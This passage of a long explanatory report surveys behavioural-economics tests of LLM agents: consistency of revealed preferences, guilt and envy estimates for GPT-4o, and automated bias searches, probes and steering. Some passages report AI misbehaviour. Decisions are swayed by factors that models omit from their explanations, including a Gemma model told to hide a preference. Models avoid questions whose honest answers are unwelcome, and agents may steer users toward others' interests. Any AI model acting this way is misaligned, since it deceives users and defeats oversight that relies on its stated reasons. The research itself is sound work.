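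Text unrelated to the purchase may also influence an agent. *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*, a paper by Ben-Zion and others, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shopped for groceries on a fixed budget. According to SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the agents first read either a neutral passage or a distressing account, such as one of a car crash or an ambush. The average healthiness of their baskets fell by 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the distressing accounts, compared with about 0.007 after neutral text.

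The blog also reports effects of 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations, but the fall of 0.105 is more informative, because an agent's choices may vary so little from run to run that even a small change looks large in standard deviations. The error was that a story about a car crash changed the shopping at all. A less healthy basket was not in itself a mistake, since nobody had asked the agents to buy healthy food. The story could have had this effect without anything like anxiety in the model, if text about frightened people tends to appear alongside text about comfort food.

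## Estimating a model's preferences from its choices

The shopping experiments measured how price, position and other features changed what an agent bought. Economists often want something more general, a single set of preferences that explains an agent's choices and predicts new ones. To infer these revealed preferences, they observe many choices, test whether any stable utility function could have produced them, and then estimate that function's parameters. The test comes first because a computer can fit a formula to any set of answers, even random ones.

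### Testing for consistency

Suppose a respondent has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes, and the prices change between rounds.

| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Basket bought | Cost of the other round's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 80 |

These purchases contradict each other. In round 1, the respondent could have bought the round 2 basket and had 20 points left for more food, so they must have preferred the round 1 basket. By the same reasoning, their choice in round 2 shows that they preferred the round 2 basket, but no utility function can rank each basket above the other.

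The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including longer loops in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Afriat's 1967 theorem shows that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. To score imperfect choices, economists shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In the example this happens at 80 points, because neither budget would then buy the other basket with points left over. The score is therefore 0.8, and a perfect score is 1.

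In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The model made 25 budget choices in each of four areas: two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or someone else, and meat or tomatoes. They repeated the procedure 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. GPT-3.5's choices were more consistent than people's in all four areas.

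But its consistency fell significantly when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the model could buy the same baskets either way. It also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 baskets instead of dividing the points itself. A high score does not require good judgement. A program that always spent 50 points on each food would score 1, as would one that spent everything on meat.

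### Guilt and envy

When choices are consistent enough, researchers can pick a formula for utility and estimate its parameters. For choices that affect two people, many use one that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999:

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The envy parameter, α, is how much the player's utility falls for each unit by which the other player is ahead. The guilt parameter, β, is how much it falls for each unit by which the player is ahead. Both are zero for a player who cares only about their own payoff.

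In the dictator game, one player divides 10 units and the other has no say. Giving away one unit costs the player one unit but reduces their lead by two, because the other player gains one. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if 2β is greater than 1, which means β must be greater than 0.5. Giving away more than half would cost the player money and also create envy, so the formula predicts that the player gives away either half or nothing.

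| Guilt parameter | Utility of keeping all 10 | Utility of giving away 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 10 − 0.24 × 10 = 7.6 | 5 |
| 0.67 | 10 − 0.67 × 10 = 3.3 | 5 |

The values in the table are estimates for people and for the 2024 model GPT-4o. They come from other games.

### GPT-4o in three games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play three games that economists use to study cooperation and fairness.

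- In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees this before choosing. Defecting against a cooperator pays best, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.
- In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest. If they do, the money grows, and the second player either returns a share or keeps everything.
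- In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split. The second player can accept it or reject it, which leaves both with very little.

Each game had six sets of payoffs, and GPT-4o went through all 18 scenarios in 50 separate sessions. It stated what it would do in each role and what it expected others to do. The researchers compared its answers with those of 112 people from an earlier study by van Leeuwen and Alger.

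| Decision | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% |
| Trust game: return a share | 33% | 95% |
| Ultimatum game: propose an equal split | 51% | 96% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

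GPT-4o returned cooperation in 98% of cases but predicted that only 67% of others would do so. For people, the two figures were much closer, at 31% and 28%.

To summarise these choices, Lu and colleagues added a third parameter, the Kantian weight κ, to the Fehr–Schmidt formula. It measures the importance a player gives to how well they would do if the other player followed the same strategy. It is named after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

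The estimates for GPT-4o differ between publications. The table shows those in the February 2026 version of the paper beside those in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later essay by three of the four researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu.

| Parameter | People | GPT-4o, essay | GPT-4o, paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Envy (α) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | not distinguishable from 0 | 0.05 |

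Both guilt estimates for GPT-4o are above 0.5, so the fitted model would share equally in the dictator game, while the fitted average person would keep everything. The Kantian weight does not change either prediction. If both players followed the same rule and were equally likely to be the dictator, each would average 5 units however they divided the money. The Kantian term is therefore the same for every split, and it only lowers the guilt needed for sharing from 0.5 to (1 − κ)/2, which is 0.45 for people.

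The envy estimates conflict, since one is about human level and the other about a fifth of it. The choices reported in the paper fit the lower estimate better. In one ultimatum game, accepting an unequal split gave the second player 20 and the first player 80, while rejecting it gave each player 10. With an envy parameter of 0.18, accepting is worth 9.2 to the second player (20 − 0.18 × 60), slightly less than the 10 from rejecting, yet GPT-4o accepted in 96% of sessions.

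### When choices hardly change with the payoffs

GPT-4o cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the payoffs were, which makes its guilt parameter hard to interpret. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose the first player has cooperated. If the second player cooperates too, both receive R. If the second player defects, they receive a larger payoff, T, and the first player is left with S. According to the Fehr–Schmidt formula, cooperating is worth R and defecting is worth T − β(T − S), so the second player should cooperate if

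β > (T − R)/(T − S)

The table applies this rule to the six versions of the game.

| T, R and S | Guilt needed to cooperate | People who cooperated | GPT-4o sessions with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 75, 20 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |
| 90, 75, 10 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 20 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 10 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 90, 55, 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 90, 45, 10 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |

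People cooperated less as the guilt needed to justify cooperating rose, as we would expect if they differ in how much they dislike being ahead. GPT-4o cooperated nearly every time. Its choices suggest a guilt parameter above 0.56 but set no upper limit, since an agent with a parameter of 0.9 would also cooperate in all six versions. The exact estimate therefore depends on the few times GPT-4o did not cooperate and on assumptions about random error.

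A model could also make the same choices by following a simple rule, "cooperate unless the other player has defected", without weighing payoffs. A version of the game in which T is 90, R is 20 and S is 10 could tell these explanations apart. Cooperating would then require a guilt parameter of at least 0.875, so an agent with 0.61 or 0.67 should defect, while an agent following the rule would still cooperate.

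Lu and colleagues also suspect a fixed rule, and the bottom row of the table supports this suspicion. If both players cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average (90 + 10)/2 = 50, more than the 45 they would get by always cooperating. A thoroughly Kantian player would therefore defect as second mover in that version, but GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of sessions.

GPT-4o did not ignore payoffs completely. When a split in the ultimatum game gave it 15 against 85, it accepted only 54% of the time. Lu and colleagues describe their estimates as a compact summary of behaviour. They warn against taking a guilt parameter of 0.67 to mean that the model has almost three times as much of whatever the parameter measures in people.

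The summary also does not apply to language models in general. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, except that they accepted unequal splits. Chen, Hansen and Lu's description of off-the-shelf assistants as "nice but naïve" does not fit either model.

### Checking that a model understands the game

A strange estimate may only mean that the model did not understand the task. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) therefore gave nine models from 2023 and 2024 a competence test before each game. Six models passed the test for the ultimatum game, which required working out how much each player would receive. Three passed the test for choices between money now and money later, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the test for gambles.

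In the ultimatum game, the models that passed generally showed more guilt and less envy than people. This matches the estimates for GPT-4o in the paper by Lu and colleagues. All three models in the waiting game discounted future money more steeply than people do. With gambles, GPT-4 Turbo took risks to avoid losses, as people do, but GPT-4 avoided risk with both gains and losses.

A model can pass a competence test and still get a meaningless parameter. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer in the ultimatum game, so the formula gave it a very large envy parameter. But envy cannot explain rejecting an even split, which leaves nobody ahead. A model that tends to answer "no", as many did in the moral dilemmas described earlier, would get the same estimate.

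In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) report three scores for each model. Their "litmus tests" measure how a model handles a trade-off that has no correct answer. In one, the model chooses on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best fits its choices. A model with a score of 5%, for example, should switch to the later payment when the amount due in a year reaches about $105. A reliability score measures how cleanly the model switches, and a competency score measures how well it follows an interest rate given in the prompt.

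In another test, the model assigns tasks to four workers over 30 rounds, with instructions to raise the company's revenue and keep the workers' pay equal. Equal pay reduces revenue by roughly 30%. A score of 0 means the model put equality first, and 1 means it put revenue first. The table shows results for six of the 16 models.

| Model | Implied interest rate | Reliability | Revenue over equality | Reliability |
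|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

All six models had competency scores of at least 0.92 on both tests, so the differences probably didn't arise because some models misunderstood the task. Neither a high interest rate nor a preference for revenue is a cognitive bias, because no norm determines which choice is right. But a company might still want to know that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would probably divide work among employees very differently from Claude 4.5 Opus.

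The reliability score shows when an average is misleading. On the pay test, Claude 4.1 Opus usually favoured equality but sometimes strongly favoured revenue, with each run scoring either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Its average of 0.19 makes this look like a mild version of the other models' preference for equality.

Fish and colleagues also looked for a link between the preferences measured in the test and the models' behaviour outside it. The companies whose models' choices most strongly favoured equal pay also had the models that Americans rated as leaning furthest towards the Democratic Party. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the comparison covers only four companies.

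### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences about almost anything. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula fitted the answers as closely as possible:

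P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

The largest models' answers were highly consistent. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. If a coin toss decided each pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicated the work with seven newer models and found similar consistency. Utilities fitted to some of the answers correctly predicted 94.4% of the others on average.

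Consistency alone is weak evidence of values, though. A model that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle of preferences either. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a position effect would look like indifference.

These are also stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing happens as a result of the model's answer. The 2026 replication also tested whether the fitted utilities affected the models' behaviour, and reports a gap between the two. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested preferences more directly by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, choosing shorter tasks for work like alphabetising than for creative work. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These preferences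 were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

### Stable preferences or artefacts of the prompt?

Researchers disagree about whether such results reveal anything lasting about a model. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite several studies, including those by Chen, Mazeika and Fish and their colleagues, in which models behaved much like the rational agents of economics textbooks, and point out that the models' training data includes those textbooks. They also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who dispute that models have stable preferences. According to *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, Khan and colleagues found that a model's apparent cultural values vary widely with the format and phrasing of the questions.

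Other results suggest that preferences are more stable than this. When Fish and colleagues added one of 36 user names to the patience test, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the name had no significant effect. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Answers depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt. The models often disagreed even about the most popular options, so a stable preference in one model is weak evidence of what the others prefer.

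The two sides are partly testing different things. Changing a user's name does not change the decision, so a model that changed its interest rate in response would be very unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes forced-choice preferences that survived translation into seven languages and new option labels, but argues that the setting where a model is deployed can still reshape them. According to Lu and colleagues, *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) similarly found orderly preferences in simple allocation games, but these were sensitive to framing and less stable in more complex tasks that unfold over time.

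There is good evidence that many recent models have consistent preferences within one type of task, and that minor rewording often doesn't change them. The evidence that preferences carry over from a short test to a different kind of work is much weaker, and an economist would need that evidence to predict an agent's behaviour on the job.

A model's preferences may remain uncertain even when its choices are perfectly consistent. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, prove that if an agent can misread which options are available, several preference rankings may explain the same choices. An agent that never recommends a certain hotel may rank it last, or may keep mistaking it for another. All its recommendations could suit a customer whose preferences differ from its own, and the difference would show only when the agent read a list correctly.

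### Changing the preferences

GPT-4o's cooperation does not appear to be only an artefact of the prompt. When Lu and colleagues told the model to be purely self-interested or to reason like a Kantian, it still cooperated at high rates and responded little to payoffs in both cases. Similarly, Ross and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 not to be averse to risk or loss did not reliably change its choices, though a single worked example could make it more cautious.

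Further training had a larger effect. Lu and colleagues trained two new versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 examples of the prisoner's dilemma with the reasoning and best strategy written out. The examples for the "rational" version came from a utility function in which guilt, envy and the Kantian weight were all zero. Those for the "moral" version used a Kantian weight of 0.5. They then ran all three games again and re-estimated the parameters.

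| Parameter | Original GPT-4o | Rational version (target) | Moral version (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| Envy | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| Kantian weight | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |

Most of the estimates moved towards their targets, but the rational version's Kantian weight moved away. This version also did not always act rationally. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected as second mover, as a selfish player should, but it always cooperated as first mover. It did so even with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, where its stated expectations implied an average payoff of about 28 from cooperating and 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too many cases where cooperating first was the best move.

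In the ultimatum game, which was not in the training examples, the rational version rejected the 85–15 split in every session. It chose 10 units over 15, which a player who cared only about money would never do.

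## Finding biases nobody thought to test for

Lu and colleagues discovered that their "rational" version of GPT-4o preferred 10 units to 15. They would have missed this if their tests had not included the ultimatum game. Any set of bias tests can reveal only the biases its designers chose to test for. Randomised experiments such as ACES can test for a wider range, but someone still has to decide which features to vary. To find other biases, researchers have used human biases as hints about where to look, had one model generate hypotheses about another, and examined models' internal activity.

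### Human biases as hypotheses

A human bias can suggest where a model might fail even if the model doesn't work like a person. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used this idea to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that completes computer programs. Code is convenient for this because researchers can check an answer by running it, without comparing the model with people.

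The framing effect shows that people can respond to irrelevant features of a question, so Jones and Steinhardt guessed that irrelevant code might mislead Codex. They put an unrelated function in front of each of 164 standard programming problems. Codex solved 32.9% of the original problems, but only 3.0% when the added function ended with "pass", a Python instruction that does nothing. With each of four other lines in place of "pass", it solved between 2.4% and 10.6%.

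Any extra text might have lowered Codex's accuracy, so the drop alone would not show that it had relied on the unrelated function. Jones and Steinhardt also counted how often the line "pass" appeared in the answers. It was in 92.7% of answers to the altered problems and 9.7% of answers to the originals.

The researchers also drew on people's habit of replacing a hard question with an easier one. They asked Codex for programs that would delete only the files that used every software package on a list. With one or two packages on the list, Codex got 90% of the prompts right. With three or more, at least 80% of its programs would have deleted the wrong files, for example by checking only for the first package. An ordinary coding test would score such a program the same as one that didn't run.

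Jones and Steinhardt suggest that programmers may tend to leave a function unfinished when the one before it is unfinished too, in which case copying "pass" is a good way to predict text. The results therefore don't show that Codex thinks like a person. The researchers used the human bias only to come up with the experiment, so the objections to reading human traits into a model's test scores don't apply.

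More recently, *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models for confirmation bias. Each model saw three numbers that obeyed a hidden rule and could propose other sets of three to learn whether they obeyed it too. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and the model guesses "even numbers rising by two". If the rule is really "any rising numbers", the model can discover its mistake by proposing 1, 2 and 3, but not by proposing 8, 10 and 12, which fit both rules. The models often chose sets that fitted their guess. Instructions that psychologists had developed for people raised the share of rules the models discovered from 42% to 56%.

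Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that models may also err in ways that people do not. GPT-4 decoded a 13-letter shift far better than a 12-letter one, which no one would have expected from a list of human biases.

### Searching with another model

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to guess which biases a model might have. They tested seven models on whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. They looked for factors that influenced a decision but did not appear as reasons in the model's explanation, because someone monitoring only the explanations would miss them.

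The search works as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3 reads 30 applications and proposes features that might sway a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it.
3. A third model checks a sample of these pairs. If too many of them differ in other relevant ways, the search drops the feature.
4. The tested model decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
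5. The search drops any feature that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of cases.
6. A statistical test determines whether the remaining features affect the decisions.

An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose o3 suggests that a lending model's decisions depend on whether applicants state their income by the year or by the month. "$60,000 a year" and "$5,000 a month" are the same income, so the difference shouldn't matter. A researcher creates 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in this way, and the lending model makes these decisions:

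| | Approves monthly version | Rejects monthly version |
|---|---|---|
| Approves yearly version | 560 | 60 |
| Rejects yearly version | 30 | 350 |

The model approves 62% of the yearly versions and 59% of the monthly ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. In 910 pairs it made the same decision twice, so only the other 90 can show an effect. If the wording made no difference, each of those 90 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

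χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this large only 0.157% of the time, so the p-value is 0.00157.

If the researcher tested 50 features, about 2.5 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of features. The corrected value is 50 × 0.00157 = 0.078, which is above 0.05, so the researcher can't report an effect. With 2,000 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 120 to 60, χ² would be 20, and the p-value would be 0.0000077. After correction it would be 0.0004, well below the threshold.

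Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first success makes a false alarm more likely. Arcuschin and colleagues checked as they went along to save money, but required much stronger evidence at the early checks.

### What the search found

The search reported 52 effects, at about $97 each. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The table gives one example of each main kind. The last column covers only the pairs in which the decision changed.

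| Decision and model | Feature | Effect on acceptance | Cited as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, Claude Sonnet 4 | Applicant from an ethnic minority | +6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Admission, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | +4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Interview, QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | +4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Loan, Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | +4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Loan, Gemma 3 12B | Correct English | +3.5 points | 1.0% |

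In one pair, a janitor with an income of $156,564 asked for a loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Neither explanation gave his ethnicity as a reason.

By my count, 46 of the 52 effects concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favour women or minorities.

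Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but have no direct evidence for this. These effects are closer to prejudice than to cognitive bias. The other six effects involve Spanish, correct English and formal writing. The effect of formal writing most resembles a framing effect, because the income, credit score and loan stay the same while the wording changes.

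The instructions to o3 probably contributed to this pattern. They asked which features a "malicious or biased human" might use and told o3 to pay special attention to protected attributes, so the automatic search still began with human ideas about bias.

Some of the 52 effects also overlap. In the hiring task alone, six of the features were different ways of signalling gender, such as changing a name or pronoun.

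### False alarms and missed biases

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 trials they told the model to hide the preference, and the search found it in 34, identifying its direction correctly each time. In another 40 they told the model to state the preference openly, and the search correctly excluded them all. When they repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time and a minority ethnicity effect twice, and no effects contradicted each other.

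None of these checks measures how often the search reports an effect that doesn't exist. The Bonferroni correction should keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% for each combination of model and task. There were 21 combinations, so about one of them might still contain a false alarm.

A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the tests. This is probably because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing. In the invented example with 2,000 pairs, that method would give an interval from just below 0 to 6 points, while a method that accounts for the pairing would give one from 1.7 to 4.3.

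Missed biases are a bigger concern. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed features. One of these was résumé length, which was removed because the longer versions also contained more achievements. A model might well favour longer résumés even when the achievements are the same, but these pairs could not show it.

The search also ignores any influence that a model cites. In a follow-up hiring test, correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects, but the search excluded it because the model gave it as a reason 79% of the time. Similarly, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had few reported effects partly because it often discussed applicants' backgrounds. A researcher who wants to find every influence would need to leave out this filter.

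Other searches start from a model's answers, which may reveal patterns that nobody would guess from the questions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change, such as further training. One program reads pairs of answers and describes how they differ. To test the description, another program uses it to judge which version wrote answers it has not seen. When the researchers used prompts to give a model one of 36 personalities, at least one description matched that personality in every run.

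Pope and colleagues use a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. The first p-value in the lending example, 0.00157, would pass if it ranked second among 50, where the limit is 0.002. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for leads, while Bonferroni is safer when a single false alarm would be harmful.

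*BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that judge other models' answers. A "teacher" model analyzes a judge's wrong verdicts and the judge's explanations of them to identify possible biases to test.

### Probes and steering

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs of bias in its activations, the numbers it computes for each token in each layer. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict something about the prompt:

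probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

Here, h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training sets w and b so that the formula sorts known examples as accurately as possible.

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) when a prompt encourages a biased shortcut and (1, 1) when it discourages one. With weights of (2, 0) and a constant of −4, the probe gives the first pair an 88% probability of coming from an encouraging prompt and the second pair 12%.

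Steering changes the activations while the model is producing its answer:

h′ = h − αv

The vector v points from one average to the other, and α sets the strength of the change. In the example, v is (1, 0) after scaling to a length of 1. With α = 1.5, the activations (3, 1) become (1.5, 1), which is closer to the average for discouraging prompts.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied both techniques to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and grouped biases into four families. One of these, social bias, is mainly about stereotypes. The figures below are averages for the two models, and the reductions are from the best steering settings.

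| Family | Example | Probe accuracy | Reduction in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate | 99.8% | 27.9% |
| Information processing | The order of two texts decides which one wins | 98.2% | 28.4% |
| Social | A stereotype fills in missing information | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Response | The model favours the first option in a survey question | 99.2% | 26.0% |

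The probe results are less impressive than they look. In Huang and colleagues' first attempt, only the unbiased prompts contained an instruction to think carefully. The probes separated the biased prompts from the unbiased ones almost perfectly even in the earliest layer, where a model has barely begun to process the text, so they were probably detecting the instruction rather than bias.

For the results in the table, both prompts contained advice of the same form, one encouraging the model to trust a shortcut and the other warning against it. This is a better design, but the probes still learned to detect which advice the prompt contained rather than whether the model's answer was biased, and a model could represent the advice accurately without following it.

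A more serious problem with the steering results is that random directions reduced bias about as much as the learned ones. Huang and colleagues tried 100 random directions and found no statistically significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. For response bias in Llama, the bias score fell by 0.130 with the learned direction and by 0.145 with random ones. They argue that the learned directions still have a small, systematic advantage, but the random ones did slightly better in three of the eight comparisons. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

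Steering a model against a bias can also damage its other abilities. On 25 standard tests, steering against judgement biases lowered Qwen's average score by 19.0 percentage points, and steering against information-processing biases lowered it by 10.8. The drop was about 1 point or less for the other two families.

Llama lost less than 1 point on average for every family, but Huang and colleagues measured this at a strength of only 0.1, which reduced bias by 5% to 9%. The reductions in the table needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 in Llama. In a preliminary check on ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 or more. A model this impaired may show less bias only because it gives fewer sensible answers.

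The probes did not transfer between models either. A probe trained on one model was right 49.7% of the time on the other, no better than a coin toss. This is unsurprising, because there is no reason to expect activations in the same place in two separately trained models to mean the same thing. So researchers would have to train new probes and find new steering directions for each model.

Other studies also report mixed success with steering. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that probes could recognise kinds of framing absent from their training examples. Steering changed the behaviour of some models, including Mistral-7B, but had little effect on others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, which score answers during post-training. A simple internal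 adjustment reduced some of the models' biases without making their scores less accurate, but other biases persisted.

### Bias or legitimate reason?

The three approaches differ in what they can discover and how much access they need.

| Approach | What it can discover | Access needed | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biases as hypotheses | Failures suggested by known human errors, even in new kinds of work | The model's answers | Whether the cause is the same as in people |
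| Automated search | Effects of any feature that another model proposes and can vary cleanly | Answers to many paired prompts, plus explanations when looking for unmentioned influences | That no other biases exist |
| Probes and steering | Internal signs of a bias that researchers have already named | The model's activations | That the model uses what a probe detects, unless steering has a specific effect |

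Probes of this kind are a poor way to find unknown biases, since someone has to supply labelled examples first. They are more useful for investigating a bias that another method has found. Outsiders can usually use these probes only on open models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' activations.

None of the approaches can show by itself whether an influence is a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word for any systematic effect on decisions and leave it to others to judge whether the effect is justified. In one of their further tests, on 281 features, the only effect they reported was that Gemma 2 9B favoured applicants whose loans were small compared with their incomes, as any sensible lender would. The published p-value, 0.001, is also above the corrected threshold of 0.00018, so this effect may be a false positive.

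The judgement is easiest when two versions contain the same information, as with yearly and monthly income. Formal writing is harder to judge. A lender might argue that people who write carefully also repay their debts more reliably, but would need repayment records to support that claim, because no experiment on the model could settle it.

A further experiment can sometimes clarify what a model is responding to. A preference for Spanish speakers could reflect the value of a second language, so Arcuschin and colleagues tried other languages on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German mostly had effects close to zero. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, although the samples were small and the results were not corrected for multiple tests.

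*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human judgement as the norm. It reports a possible bias in a reward model only if changing the suspected feature has the predicted effect on the score and the model's preference conflicts with people's. This helps screen out features that people also value, such as accuracy. But it would also screen out any bias that people share, so it could miss a reward model's preference for the usual wrong answer to the Linda problem.

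## What follows for regulators who test AI agents

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to require AI agents to pass tests from behavioural economics. Several UK regulators have published their views on agents, and they rely on existing law, which makes a firm responsible for what its agent does and mostly leaves the choice of tests to the firm.

### What regulators do now

In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, published a guidance document and a research report, *Agentic AI and consumers*. The report describes the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" and steers its user towards products that suit someone else. It also raises the possibility that agents setting prices for rival firms could weaken competition without any contact between the firms, but it sets no test for either problem.

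The CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), is more practical. A firm is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent, and a breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA tells firms to test agents before deployment, for example with A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system, or unit testing, which checks that software gives the required output for a given input. After deployment, people should keep checking the agent's decisions.

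One of the CMA's examples is a service whose agent recommends the cheapest deals that match a customer's preferences. The agent's results must be accurate and meet the customer's criteria. An agent that favoured whichever deal came first on the page could easily break this rule, although the guidance does not mention position effects.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, helps some of them test AI through its AI Live Testing scheme. Staff from the FCA and Advai, a company that evaluates AI systems, work with firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the uses tested included debt resolution and financial advice. The scheme is a service that firms apply for, not a licence. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice that draw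 partly on this work.

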